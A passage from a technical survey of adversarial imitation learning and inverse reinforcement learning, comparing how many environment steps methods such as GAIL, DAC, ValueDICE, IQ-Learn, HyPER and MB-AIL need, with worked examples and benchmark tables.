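The figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they are step budgets, not minimum requirements. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL needs up to 25 million steps to converge. In one of their comparisons, replacing TRPO with PPO, a simpler algorithm of the same type, reduced this to about 10 million. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of about 3 million for simulated walking robots. Kostrikov and colleagues' own method reuses old data and cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 10 on average.

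Ho and Ermon expected that starting with a cloned policy instead of a random one would greatly reduce the number of environment samples needed. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents and found very little gain in most environments. The cloned policy starts well but usually deteriorates quickly, because its first updates come from a discriminator and a value estimate that are still random.

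### A reward hidden at one leaf

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a worst case for the search in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The task is shaped like a tree, where every decision leads to a new branch and no branches rejoin. The reward is zero everywhere except at one leaf. Until the learner reaches that leaf, every run earns zero, so the reward gives no sign of whether it is getting closer.

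With two actions and H decisions, there are 2^H leaves. A learner that never tries the same leaf twice needs on average about 500 runs to find the rewarded leaf for H = 10, about 500,000 for H = 20, and over 500 million for H = 30. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each candidate reward may have to repeat this search whenever the reward moves to another leaf.

GAIL takes only a small policy step per round, but Ren and colleagues argue that any adversarial method may still have to solve one hard exploration problem before it finishes. In their experiments with small updates like these, the discriminator kept detecting new differences between learner and expert during the first 100,000 steps, and the expert's lead under the current reward repeatedly began to grow again.

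The search looks especially wasteful because the learner already has recordings of an expert walking to a good leaf. GAIL gives these recordings to the discriminator but not to the policy. Ren and colleagues also show that the learner may be searching for the best policy under each reward when it only needs to match the expert. In their example, the reward gives one point to the expert's leaf and one more to some other leaf. Depending on where the points fall along the tree, the best policy might skip the expert's leaf and visit a different leaf from one round to the next.

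Real discriminators rarely produce rewards this sparse. Orsini and colleagues note that theirs do not, and a neural network usually assigns some reward to behaviour that merely resembles the expert's. A tree with 1,000 binary decisions would have 2^1000 leaves, but GAIL learned tasks of 1,000 steps in the equivalent of 25,000 full runs. The tree example rules out a general guarantee that this kind of search needs few environment samples, but it does not predict how many are needed to teach a simulated robot to walk.

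### Every twentieth step

The figure of 200 expert transitions understates how many steps the expert took. Following Ho and Ermon, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each recorded run, so 50 steps represent a run of about 1,000. The expert therefore took about 4,000 steps to record four demonstrations, and the learner receives only 5 per cent of them. Kostrikov and colleagues say they did this to make the task harder, and add that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when full trajectories are used.

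Thinning the data hurts cloning much more than adversarial imitation. Cloning has to infer the action at each of the 19 missing steps. An adversarial learner needs only a rough estimate of how often the expert visits each kind of state, and a walking robot's motion is so repetitive that 50 scattered samples probably provide a fairly good one. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) describes thinning as a widely adopted test and reports that keeping one state pair in ten lowered its own method's average score only from 99 to 96.

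Li and colleagues tested cloning without the thinning. Given one complete trajectory, it nearly matched the expert on the usual simulated robots once they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) had found that cloning usually failed with one trajectory and succeeded with ten. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, because their cloned policies did well early in training and then got worse.

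They also explain why one run can be enough. The simulated robots behave almost deterministically and always start from nearly the same position, so a policy that copies the recorded actions stays close to the recorded path, and its errors rarely compound. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of the case where adversarial imitation should help most, when chance takes the learner to states missing from the demonstrations. In the 20-state test by Xu and colleagues, which has random transitions, cloning failed badly even with a complete demonstration. Adversarial imitation does have an advantage over cloning, but the standard benchmark exaggerates it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) also calls for benchmarks that cloning cannot easily solve.

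### Rewards for staying upright

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. On Hopper the run ends when the robot falls, and the usual implementation gives zero reward after that. A robot that stays upright therefore collects more reward, however the discriminator scores its movements.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent performs with this survival bonus alone. They used no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every pair, so each step earned the same reward of 0.69. The agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning in the same comparison.

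The bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. Half of the expert's steps go from 1 to 2 and half from 2 to the goal. Half of the learner's steps go from 1 to 2, a quarter go from 2 back to 1, and a quarter go from 2 to the goal. The best discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the reward encourages the learner to keep circling. In one experiment of this kind, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, and GAIL's reward failed completely despite 600 full human demonstrations.

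Changing the sign only reverses the bias, because the reward log D is always negative and so encourages the agent to end the run early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1. An algorithm biased toward long or short runs does well on one and badly on the other, and its score on the favourable task is "spuriously high".

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem by treating the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can then distinguish a fall from the expert's behaviour. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable run lengths, but the advantage disappeared with this fix. The software library imitation now raises an error by default when a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on runs of variable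 length.

The survival bonus cannot explain all of GAIL's success. HalfCheetah runs always have the same length, so staying upright earns nothing extra. GAIL still matched the expert there with four demonstrations. On Hopper, survival alone accounts for about a third of the expert's score, and GAIL reached the full score.

In most of these tests, the expert is also a trained program, which behaves far more consistently than a person. Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrations from programs and people on simulated tasks in which a robot hand opens a door or hammers a nail. With human demonstrations, the discriminator overfitted more easily and a different reward formula worked best. On the door task, the learner did better when the discriminator ignored the expert's actions. People could stop recording when they finished, but the learner always had to continue for 200 steps, so it may have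 been unable to match their demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from programs are a poor substitute for human ones, so four demonstrations from a trained Hopper are weak evidence of how many a person would have to give.

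## Reducing interaction without learning a model

GAIL collects 50,000 environment steps, uses them for one policy update and then discards them. The obvious way to need fewer steps is to reuse them. Off-policy reinforcement learning algorithms do this by storing every step in a replay buffer and continuing to train on it, even when a much older version of the policy chose the action.

### Reusing old experience

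Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) replaces TRPO with TD3, which learns Q from the buffer and moves the policy towards actions with higher Q. Each time the learner draws a step from the buffer, DAC uses the latest discriminator to compute its reward rather than storing rewards in the buffer, so old data remain usable even though the reward keeps changing.

The discriminator is harder to train this way. In GAIL it compares the expert with the current policy, but in DAC it compares the expert with the buffer, which is a mixture of all the policies so far. Suppose a river has two equally good bridges and the expert uses each half the time. The buffer holds 800 trips over the left bridge and 200 over the right, mostly from early in training, and the learner now uses both equally. The best discriminator would give each bridge a reward of 0.69 if it used only fresh trips,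 but with the buffer it gives the left bridge 0.49 and the right bridge 1.25. The older trips therefore push the learner towards the right bridge, even though it already matches the expert.

The standard correction multiplies each stored step by an importance weight, ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_buffer(s,a). Here left-hand trips would get a weight of 0.625 and right-hand trips 2.5, which would restore the equal split. But in a large environment both frequencies are hard to estimate, and a few steps with very large weights can dominate an update. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out, and the algorithm still worked well. Their average tenfold reduction would bring GAIL's 25 million steps down to about 2.5 million.

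*Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2019) introduces a similar method called SAM. Its discriminator trains on the newest steps first and then on steps from the buffer, so the current policy always has some influence. SAM's policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution, which lets the learner use the slope of the learned reward as well as its value. The slope indicates how to change an action to raise its reward. Blondé and Kalousis report savings in interaction of up to several orders of magnitude, but that is a best case, and the tenfold average for DAC is probably the better guide.

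Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, prove that the weights can safely be left out. In each of n training rounds, their learner changes its policy by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Data from the last m policies are therefore out of date by at most about m/√n, which approaches zero as n grows, provided m grows more slowly than √n.

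Within that limit, a larger m gives the discriminator more data, but the data is staler. The best m is roughly (S/(HAB))^(1/3), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of a run and B the number of new runs per round. With a million states, ten actions, 100-step runs and one new run per round, the best m is about ten policies, ignoring constants.

The formula seems too cautious. For an empty 9 × 9 room with five actions and 27-step runs, it limits reuse to data from less than one policy. But when Chen and colleagues reused data from 32 policies, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 steps, while a learner without reuse needed more than 10,000. Their theorem also does not cover DAC, because DAC reuses all past data. The algorithm in the proof is not model-free, since it updates its policy using a table of transition counts.

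### Folding the reward into a value function

ValueDICE, the method introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, avoids the mismatch with the buffer by rewriting the objective so that it no longer needs fresh data. It measures the difference between learner and expert by KL divergence, which satisfies

−KL = min over x of [ log(average of eˣ over the expert's steps) − (average of x over the learner's steps) ]

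The function x(s,a) does the discriminator's job. At its best value, it equals the log of the learner's visits divided by the expert's. Only the second average requires the learner's own steps. ValueDICE removes it by writing x as a difference between successive values of another function, ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ × (average of ν(s′,a′))

where a′ is the learner's next action. The discounted sum of x along a run is then

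(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + … = ν₀

Everything cancels except the value at the start, so the objective needs only the expert's steps and a set of starting states. The function ν is a kind of Q function for the log ratio, and the policy learns to choose actions that make ν small. ValueDICE therefore has no separate reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. With one demonstration, it matched or beat DAC on every task except Walker2d, where it ended slightly lower.

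Even with the cancellation, the learner has no information about places the expert never went. If the learner chooses the ford at the fork and the expert never does, the KL divergence is infinite. That is enough reason to avoid the ford, but it does not help a traveller who has already been swept downstream. The practical version of ValueDICE therefore mixes replay data, with a weight of 0.1, into both sides of the comparison, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

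Later work found the method fragile. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues argue that using replay data changes the original problem, and that the derivation relies on an assumption about the data that rarely holds during training. They also note that the objective takes the log of an average, so estimates from small batches are biased. If eˣ is 1 in one batch and 9 in another, the log of the average is 1.61, but averaging the two batches' logs gives 1.10. The ValueDICE paper had acknowledged this bias and reported that correcting it made little difference on the benchmarks. But *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from several learning algorithms. The results depended heavily on the demonstrations, and ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

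ValueDICE also still trains ν and the policy against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed this contest. Their starting point is the first equation of maximum causal entropy, solved for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Every Q corresponds to exactly one reward, and Q also determines the policy, exp(Q − V). The learner can therefore search over Q alone, by maximising

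(average of φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s′)) over the expert's steps) − (1−γ) × (average of V at the start)

The first term raises the implied reward on the expert's steps, and φ keeps that reward from becoming extreme. The second term lowers the value of the policy that Q implies. If Q is a table, this objective has a single peak, so training needs no adversary or inner loop. With continuous actions, V has no simple formula, and IQ-Learn trains a separate policy to approximate it. The online version also uses ValueDICE's cancellation in reverse, replacing the value at the start with V(s) − γV(s′) averaged over steps from a buffer.

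The table gives the final scores that Garg and colleagues report for simulated robots with one demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

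With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn converged on three Atari games in about 300,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning from the true reward took more than a million, and GAIL and ValueDICE were still playing almost at random by then.

The drawback is that Q depends on both what the expert wants and how the environment behaves. To recover a reward, Garg and colleagues compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each transition. At the ford, where Q is 4, this gives 4 − 12 = −8 for a successful crossing and 4 − 2 = 2 for a failed one (ignoring discounting). The average over the original river's outcomes is zero, which is correct. In the shallow stream, where every crossing succeeds, an agent using these rewards would receive −8 each time, value wading at 4 and almost never wade, although the expert would wade on 88 per cent of trips. Averaging the rewards over many crossings of the original river first would solve this,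 but it takes more interaction or a model. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on dynamics prevents simple transfer, even though their learned rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones on Hopper.

Ren and colleagues doubt that methods based on Q can give consistent results when the demonstrations come from several environments, such as cars whose wheels have different friction. In their tests, in which random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones, IQ-Learn did worse than cloning on some tasks and was unstable on others. They suspect that it has difficulty representing randomness implicitly. The squared penalty that Garg and colleagues use to limit the reward may be one cause. The algorithm uses only one next state at a time, so the penalty also includes the variance of V(s′), which is 16 at the ford. The learner can then improve its objective by giving good and bad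 outcomes more similar values.

### Restarting where the expert has been

The methods so far make better use of each step, but the learner still has to find good behaviour by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They address this by starting the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations.

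In the easiest version to follow, the learner first learns the last decision by restarting from states the expert reached just before the end. It then restarts one step earlier and learns that decision while following the policy it already has for the last step, and so on back to the start. In a tree with 30 binary decisions and a reward at the expert's leaf, this takes 60 trials, whereas an ordinary search takes about 500 million on average. In general, the number of interactions per decision is at most proportional to H³A²/ε², times a logarithm, where ε is the tolerated error.

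Behavioural cloning also trains only on the expert's states, but the restarted learner has the advantage of running its own policy to the end of the task. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a walk along three rows, where the goal is to stay in the top two. The expert stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's second step sometimes slips down a row, and its later steps go straight ahead. A cloned first step also goes straight, so after a slip the learner earns no reward for the rest of the run. The restarted learner instead learns to move up on the first step, which earns more because a slip then only takes it back to the middle row.

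Restarting from the expert's states does not always help. If a mistake takes the learner over a cliff, nothing it learned at those states applies, and its loss can grow with the square of the task's length, as in cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which restarts from an expert state with probability α and from the normal start otherwise. They tested it with 25 demonstrations, adding random actions to the locomotion tasks because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER learned significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. α = 0.5 worked best for walking robots, and α = 1 for a four-legged robot in a maze, where finding the way is harder. However, Ren and colleagues, who include all four of FILTER's creators, later disclosed that the strongest maze results also relied on training with the expert's actions. In their own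 tests, FILTER with restarts alone scored zero in the maze.

The larger obstacle is the need to reset the learner to any state in the demonstrations. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can restart a real robot in the middle of a stride.

### Competing only with the expert

Restarts work because the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward. Ren and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem that also covers methods without restarts. Suppose training lasts n rounds, with reward fₜ and policy πₜ in round t. Write gapₜ(f) for the expert's return under f minus that of πₜ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

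(1/n) Σₜ gapₜ(fₜ) ≤ a

max over f of (1/n) Σₜ gapₜ(f) ≤ (1/n) Σₜ gapₜ(fₜ) + b

The first means that the learner nearly keeps up with the expert, on average, under the rewards it actually faced. The second means that no single fixed reward would have separated expert and learner much better than the sequence of rewards did. Standard methods such as gradient ascent satisfy it with a b that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Now let the final learner pick one of the n policies at random before each run. If the true reward r is among the rewards allowed, then

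(final learner's loss under r) = (1/n) Σₜ gapₜ(r) ≤ max over f of (1/n) Σₜ gapₜ(f) ≤ (1/n) Σₜ gapₜ(fₜ) + b ≤ a + b

The first inequality holds because r is one of the candidates for f, and the other two hold by assumption. No step requires πₜ to be the best policy for fₜ. In the tree where the reward favours the expert's leaf and one other leaf, the learner can go to the expert's leaf every time.

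The theorem leaves open how to perform as well as the expert with little interaction. Hybrid Policy Emulation (HyPE), the model-free method in the same paper, does this by training Q and the policy on a mixture of the learner's steps and the expert's. This gives the learner examples of highly rewarded behaviour from the beginning, without requiring restarts from chosen states. In simulation, HyPE learned faster than FILTER. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also puts expert steps into the buffer, and uses the expert's recorded next action, instead of the learner's guess, to estimate the value of what follows. It also reports much faster learning on simulated robots.

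*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a good objection to this approach. Expert data show that one path through the tree is good but not that the others are bad, so a standard algorithm may still have to try them all. HyPE's guarantee avoids this only by making strong assumptions about the environment and about how well the learner's functions can represent Q. Even then, keeping the loss proportional to H instead of H² takes on the order of H² updates in the inner loop. For a task of 1,000 steps, that is about a million updates per round, while the experiments used a million environment steps in total. HyPE is probably fast in practice more because neural networks generalise from the expert's path to similar ones than because of anything in the proof.

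OPT-AIL makes the search more deliberate instead of restricting it. The algorithm, introduced by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, alternates between two optimisation problems. The first updates the reward using the history of past policies. The second looks for a Q-function that is consistent with the recorded transitions and the current reward, and that also gives the starting state a high value. This makes the learner optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. If it has never waded, it can assume that the ford works well, so it tries the crossing, records the failures and lowers its estimate. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees were mostly limited to tables or linear functions, while OPT-AIL allows general functions, including neural networks, with polynomial bounds on both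 demonstrations and interaction. These bounds don't account for the harm that failed attempts can cause, such as being swept away at the ford.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The guarantees for FILTER and HyPE assume that some policy available to the learner behaves exactly like the expert. This assumption can fail when a self-driving car does not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, or when a humanoid robot's joints differ from a person's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption.

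Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, a learner may need about as many queries as it has policies to choose from, which can be as many as 2^H. This holds even if the learner knows the true reward and can ask for the expert's Q at any state.

They then show that local search from expert states can still work if the learner's policies are flexible enough. Their measure of inflexibility, ε_Π, compares two improvements to the learner's current policy, averaged over the expert's states. One comes from choosing the best action freely in each state, and the other from the best policy the learner can actually represent. ε_Π is the largest difference between the two under any allowed reward and any current policy. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss after n rounds is at most

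H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(log(number of rewards)/n)

where ε is the error of the policy search. More interaction reduces the second and third terms, but the first is permanent. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that it grows only linearly with the length of the task, unlike the compounding error of cloning. This is true when ε_Π stays roughly constant, but ε_Π can be as large as H, and then the bound is quadratic again. They also acknowledge that the condition ignores whether a learner can recover from its mistakes.

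The expert's states may also be the wrong places for the learner to practise. If the expert crosses a bridge too narrow for the learner, restarting the learner on the far side prepares it for places it will never reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend restarting from states that the best policy available to the learner would visit. Their algorithm, GUITAR, can take these states from other recordings, such as those of a less skilled robot with the same body. They tested it in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route, and it was the only interactive method that solved the maze. However, its restart states came from an optimal policy for the blocked maze, which nobody would have before solving the problem.

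## Learning the model from the learner's own experience

A learner that already acts in the environment can use the results to correct a transition model, then do most of its practice in that model. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) showed how much a demonstration simplifies this. Earlier algorithms for unknown environments deliberately steered towards states they could not yet predict, which Abbeel and Ng considered far too dangerous for their autonomous helicopter. Their first crash happened during manual exploration, when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme positions and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

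Their own algorithm never explores on purpose. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a model to the recordings, finds the best policy in that model and tries it out. If the policy does nearly as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the learner adds the failed runs to its data, refits the model and plans again. The reward is known in this setting, so the learner can measure how well it did.

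### Each failure corrects the model

Write V for a policy's value in the real environment and V̂ for its value in the model. Suppose the learner's policy does worse than the expert's by more than α. Then

V̂(learner) ≥ V̂(expert) ≈ V(expert) > V(learner) + α

The first step holds because the planner could have chosen the expert's policy but rated another higher. The second holds because the demonstrations cover the expert's route, so the model estimates its value correctly. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of the learner's policy by about α. By the simulation lemma, this can happen only if the policy often visits state-action pairs where the model is wrong, and the failed runs contain data on exactly those pairs. The model needs only a limited number of visits to each pair to predict it well, so the number of failures is also limited. Abbeel and Ng prove that this number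 grows at most polynomially with the number of states.

In the river-crossing example, suppose the model's belief in a 0.9 success rate carries as much weight as ten past trials, nine of them successful. The learner tries the ford and fails. The estimate drops to 9/11, or 0.82, which makes the ford worth 10.2. The road is worth 10, so the learner tries the ford again. After a second failure, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, and the ford is worth 9.5, so the learner takes the road from then on. Since four crossings in five fail, the learner has a 97 per cent chance of giving up the ford within four attempts. It would probably need hundreds of demonstrations to see the expert cross even once.

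The estimate of 0.75 is still far from the true 0.2, and a learner that always takes the best-looking route has no reason to improve it. This error does no harm if the goal is to perform as well as the expert, but it matters for recovering the reward, because the learner would still have to invent a penalty of 5.5 on water to explain why the expert almost never wades. That penalty would also discourage the further crossings that could correct the model.

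### Why the model needs both kinds of data

Abbeel and Ng assume that some model in the learner's chosen class describes the environment exactly. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) drops this assumption. No linear model of a helicopter, for instance, is accurate everywhere, so the learner has to decide where its model should be accurate.

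They show that the learner's loss relative to the expert is at most

planning error + γC/(1−γ)² × ½ (model error on the learner's visits + model error on the expert's visits)

where C is the range of possible costs per step and the model error is the average L1 distance. Half the sum of the two errors is simply the average error on a dataset that comes half from the learner and half from the expert. A learner that fits its model to such a dataset is therefore reducing the bound directly.

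If the model trains only on the expert's data, nothing limits its error in the states the learner visits. Training mainly on the learner's data makes a model that cannot fit all the data less accurate on the expert's route, and the planner may then miss that route even though it is known to work.

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm draws half of each new batch from the expert, or another source of good behaviour, and half from the current policy. It then refits the model to all the data collected so far. Ross and Bagnell treat this as a version of DAgger in which the expert doesn't have to correct the learner, because the environment supplies the correct next state. If the algorithm fails to find a good policy, no model in the class fits the combined data well, and the designer needs a richer class.

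Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In the simpler hovering task, each method collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm used the expert only in the first round, so expert data made up 2 per cent of the final dataset. It improved on the initial policy and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of fresh expert data. The balanced method outperformed it, as well as models fitted to expert data alone. It also outperformed the expert controller, which relied on a linear approximation that was poor in the states strong noise pushed the helicopter into.

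The balanced method needs new expert data in every round, which later work often avoids. Over those 50 rounds, this comes to about 2,500 transitions. A learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can give them half the weight by sampling them repeatedly, but this adds no new information about the expert's route.

### HyPER: restarting inside the model

Ren and colleagues brought this idea to inverse reinforcement learning with HyPER, the model-based counterpart of HyPE. In each round, HyPER updates the reward to separate the learner from the expert. It runs the current policy in the environment and updates the model on equal amounts of new and expert data. It then improves the policy inside the model, starting many of the simulated runs from states in the demonstrations.

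A learned model can start from any state, so HyPER gets the benefit of FILTER's restarts without resetting the real environment. HyPER uses real interaction only to test the policy and improve the model, and it searches for a better policy in simulation. Ren and colleagues expect this to beat HyPE where the dynamics are easy to model.

The implementation uses an ensemble of seven networks and keeps its simulated runs short, growing them from one step to 25, to limit how far prediction errors can accumulate. On four simulated walking robots, with 64 demonstrations and random actions mixed in to make the task harder, HyPER and HyPE earned the highest rewards of all the methods. HyPER ran for 150,000 environment steps, while the model-free methods ran for a million.

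Those figures are budgets that Ren and colleagues chose, so they don't show that HyPER needs 6.7 times fewer steps to reach a given score. On some of the robots, HyPE too reached the expert's level well before its budget ran out. HyPER also makes 20 policy updates per environment step to HyPE's one. In total, it makes 3 million updates, compared with HyPE's 1 million, and it also has to train seven models and simulate runs in them.

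The results are more striking in a large maze that a four-legged robot had to find its way through, where GAIL-like methods, IQ-Learn and FILTER all scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than behavioural cloning unless it could restart from expert states in the real environment. HyPER did better than cloning without needing such restarts, and it reached cloning's level with roughly a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with them. HyPER's simulated runs began near the end of the recorded routes at first, then gradually earlier, so the learner already knew how to continue from each stretch it practised.

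However, every method in the maze had access to a dataset of 999,000 transitions. Ren and colleagues trained the model on 80,000 of them before any interaction, after finding that samples of 10,000 or 25,000 left some corners of the maze with almost no data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can greatly reduce interaction when recorded transitions are plentiful, but not that it can do so with a handful of demonstrations.

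### World models without a reward

Researchers had combined learned models with imitation before HyPER, for example in guided cost learning. In 2016, MGAIL added a learned model to GAIL so that the discriminator's gradient could reach the policy through the predicted states. V-MAIL (2021) learned a compact model from images and trained the policy inside it, and EfficientImitate (2022) combined adversarial imitation with EfficientZero, a planning algorithm that had mastered Atari games with little data. These methods all had to learn a reward or discriminator alongside the model, which adds another component that keeps changing during training.

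*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024) removes this part. Its method, IQ-MPC, combines a learned model with IQ-Learn, which trains a Q-function directly. An encoder compresses the state into a vector z, a dynamics network predicts the next vector z′ from z and the action, a third network estimates Q, and a fourth proposes actions. Because the model only predicts the encoder's next output, it never has to reconstruct an image. All four networks train on both the learner's experience and the demonstrations.

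To choose an action, IQ-MPC considers 512 three-action sequences. It predicts where each sequence leads and adds up the rewards along the way, recovering each reward from Q as IQ-Learn does. It then adds the value of the final state to account for later rewards. It generates new sequences similar to the best 64, repeats the process for six rounds and carries out only the first action of the final plan. At the next step it plans again from the state it actually reached, so a prediction error affects at most three steps of any plan.

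IQ-MPC did particularly well at controlling a simulated human hand with 39 muscles. With 100 demonstrations per task, it held an object in place in 96 per cent of trials and twirled a pen in 73 per cent. The best of the three model-free methods compared with it, which included IQ-Learn and HyPE, succeeded in 13 and 0 per cent. IQ-MPC's advantage was smaller on walking and running tasks, and HyPE did about as well on two of them.

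The demonstrations in these experiments came from TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning agent with nearly the same networks and planner as IQ-MPC. IQ-MPC could therefore easily reproduce the expert's behaviour, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. Most tasks also used far more data than GAIL's four thinned runs. The hardest, a simulated dog with 38 controls, had 1,000 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In a smaller test, 10 demonstrations were enough for a hopping robot and 5 for holding an object, though learning was slower.

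The rewards that IQ-MPC recovered also correlated better with the true rewards than IQ-Learn's did (0.88 compared with 0.49 on the hopping task). But this comparison used runs by a trained agent, so it provides little evidence about actions that both expert and learner avoid. In principle, a transition model could also fix IQ-Learn's trouble with random outcomes by averaging each reward over the possible next states. IQ-MPC can't do this because it predicts only one next state. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for deterministic environments, and report only a slight loss of performance when 1 or 2 per cent of actions were random.

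Planning with six rounds of 512 three-step sequences takes about 9,200 predictions for every action. On a simulated humanoid, IQ-MPC trained faster than HyPER but more slowly than the model-free methods. Acting directly on the fourth network's proposals, without planning, speeds up training but can make it less stable.

### Optimism when mistakes are correctable

An offline learner whose model overrates the ford will keep wading for as long as anyone runs its policy, which is why offline methods rely on pessimism. For a learner that can act, underrating the ford is the worse error, because the learner never goes there and so never collects the data that would correct the model. If it overrates the ford, it makes a few bad trips and then the model improves. Such a learner can therefore use optimism, which means planning with the most favourable model that still fits the data.

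Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, base their algorithm, MB-AIL, on this principle. Like other methods, it updates the reward adversarially. It then retains every transition model whose log-likelihood on the learner's data is within β of the best model's, and chooses the policy and retained model that together give the highest value under the current reward.

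Suppose the learner has waded n times and failed every time. A success rate of p gives these results a log-likelihood of n log(1−p), while the best-fitting rate, p = 0, gives zero. The learner therefore keeps every rate up to

p = 1 − exp(−β/n)

With β = 3, success rates of up to 95 per cent remain plausible after one failure, so the ford still looks better than the road. A second failure lowers the limit to 78 per cent, which makes the ford worth at most 9.8, so the learner takes the road. A pessimistic learner would assume the lowest plausible rate from the start and never try the ford.

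Abbeel and Ng didn't need optimism because the teacher's data made their model accurate along one good route. In its theoretical form, MB-AIL fits its models only to the learner's own runs, which don't guarantee this accuracy, so it relies on optimism instead. As long as the true environment is among the models that MB-AIL keeps, the value it predicts for its chosen policy is at least the expert's true value. If the policy then does worse than the expert, the prediction was too high, and the learner has collected useful data, just as in Abbeel and Ng's argument.

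The guarantee requires a cautious choice of β. The theorem sets it to 7 log(KM/δ), where K is the number of rounds, M measures the size of the model class and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. For 1,000 rounds, M = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 100. With the true success rate of 20 per cent, the learner would then need about 120 crossings to rule out the ford. That is too many on a river that wrecks robots, and Abbeel and Ng's objection to deliberate exploration applies here too.

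The practical version is simpler. It trains seven models on both the learner's and the expert's data, simulates one run in each and trains the policy on the run with the highest total reward. This favours optimistic models, but also lucky runs. Suppose all seven models correctly predict that 20 per cent of attempts to cross the ford succeed, and each simulates one attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 per cent, so the policy would train on data in which crossings usually succeed. More experience would not remove this bias, because the models already predict the correct success rate. The bias probably matters little in the experiments, where the simulated robots behave almost deterministically.

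The table compares MB-AIL with OPT-AIL, the model-free method that is also optimistic about untried actions. Both had 64 demonstrations.

| Task | Expert's return | OPT-AIL return | OPT-AIL steps | MB-AIL return | MB-AIL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 3,439 | 210,000 | 3,451 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 4,238 | 320,000 | 4,170 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 2,014 | 220,000 | 5,816 | 90,000 |

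On Hopper, MB-AIL reached about the same return as OPT-AIL with 3.5 times fewer steps. On Walker2d it used 2.7 times fewer steps, but its final return was lower by about 1.5 per cent of the expert's, a gap larger than the spread between either method's runs. On Humanoid, MB-AIL learned the task but OPT-AIL levelled off at about a third of the expert's return, so their step counts are not comparable.

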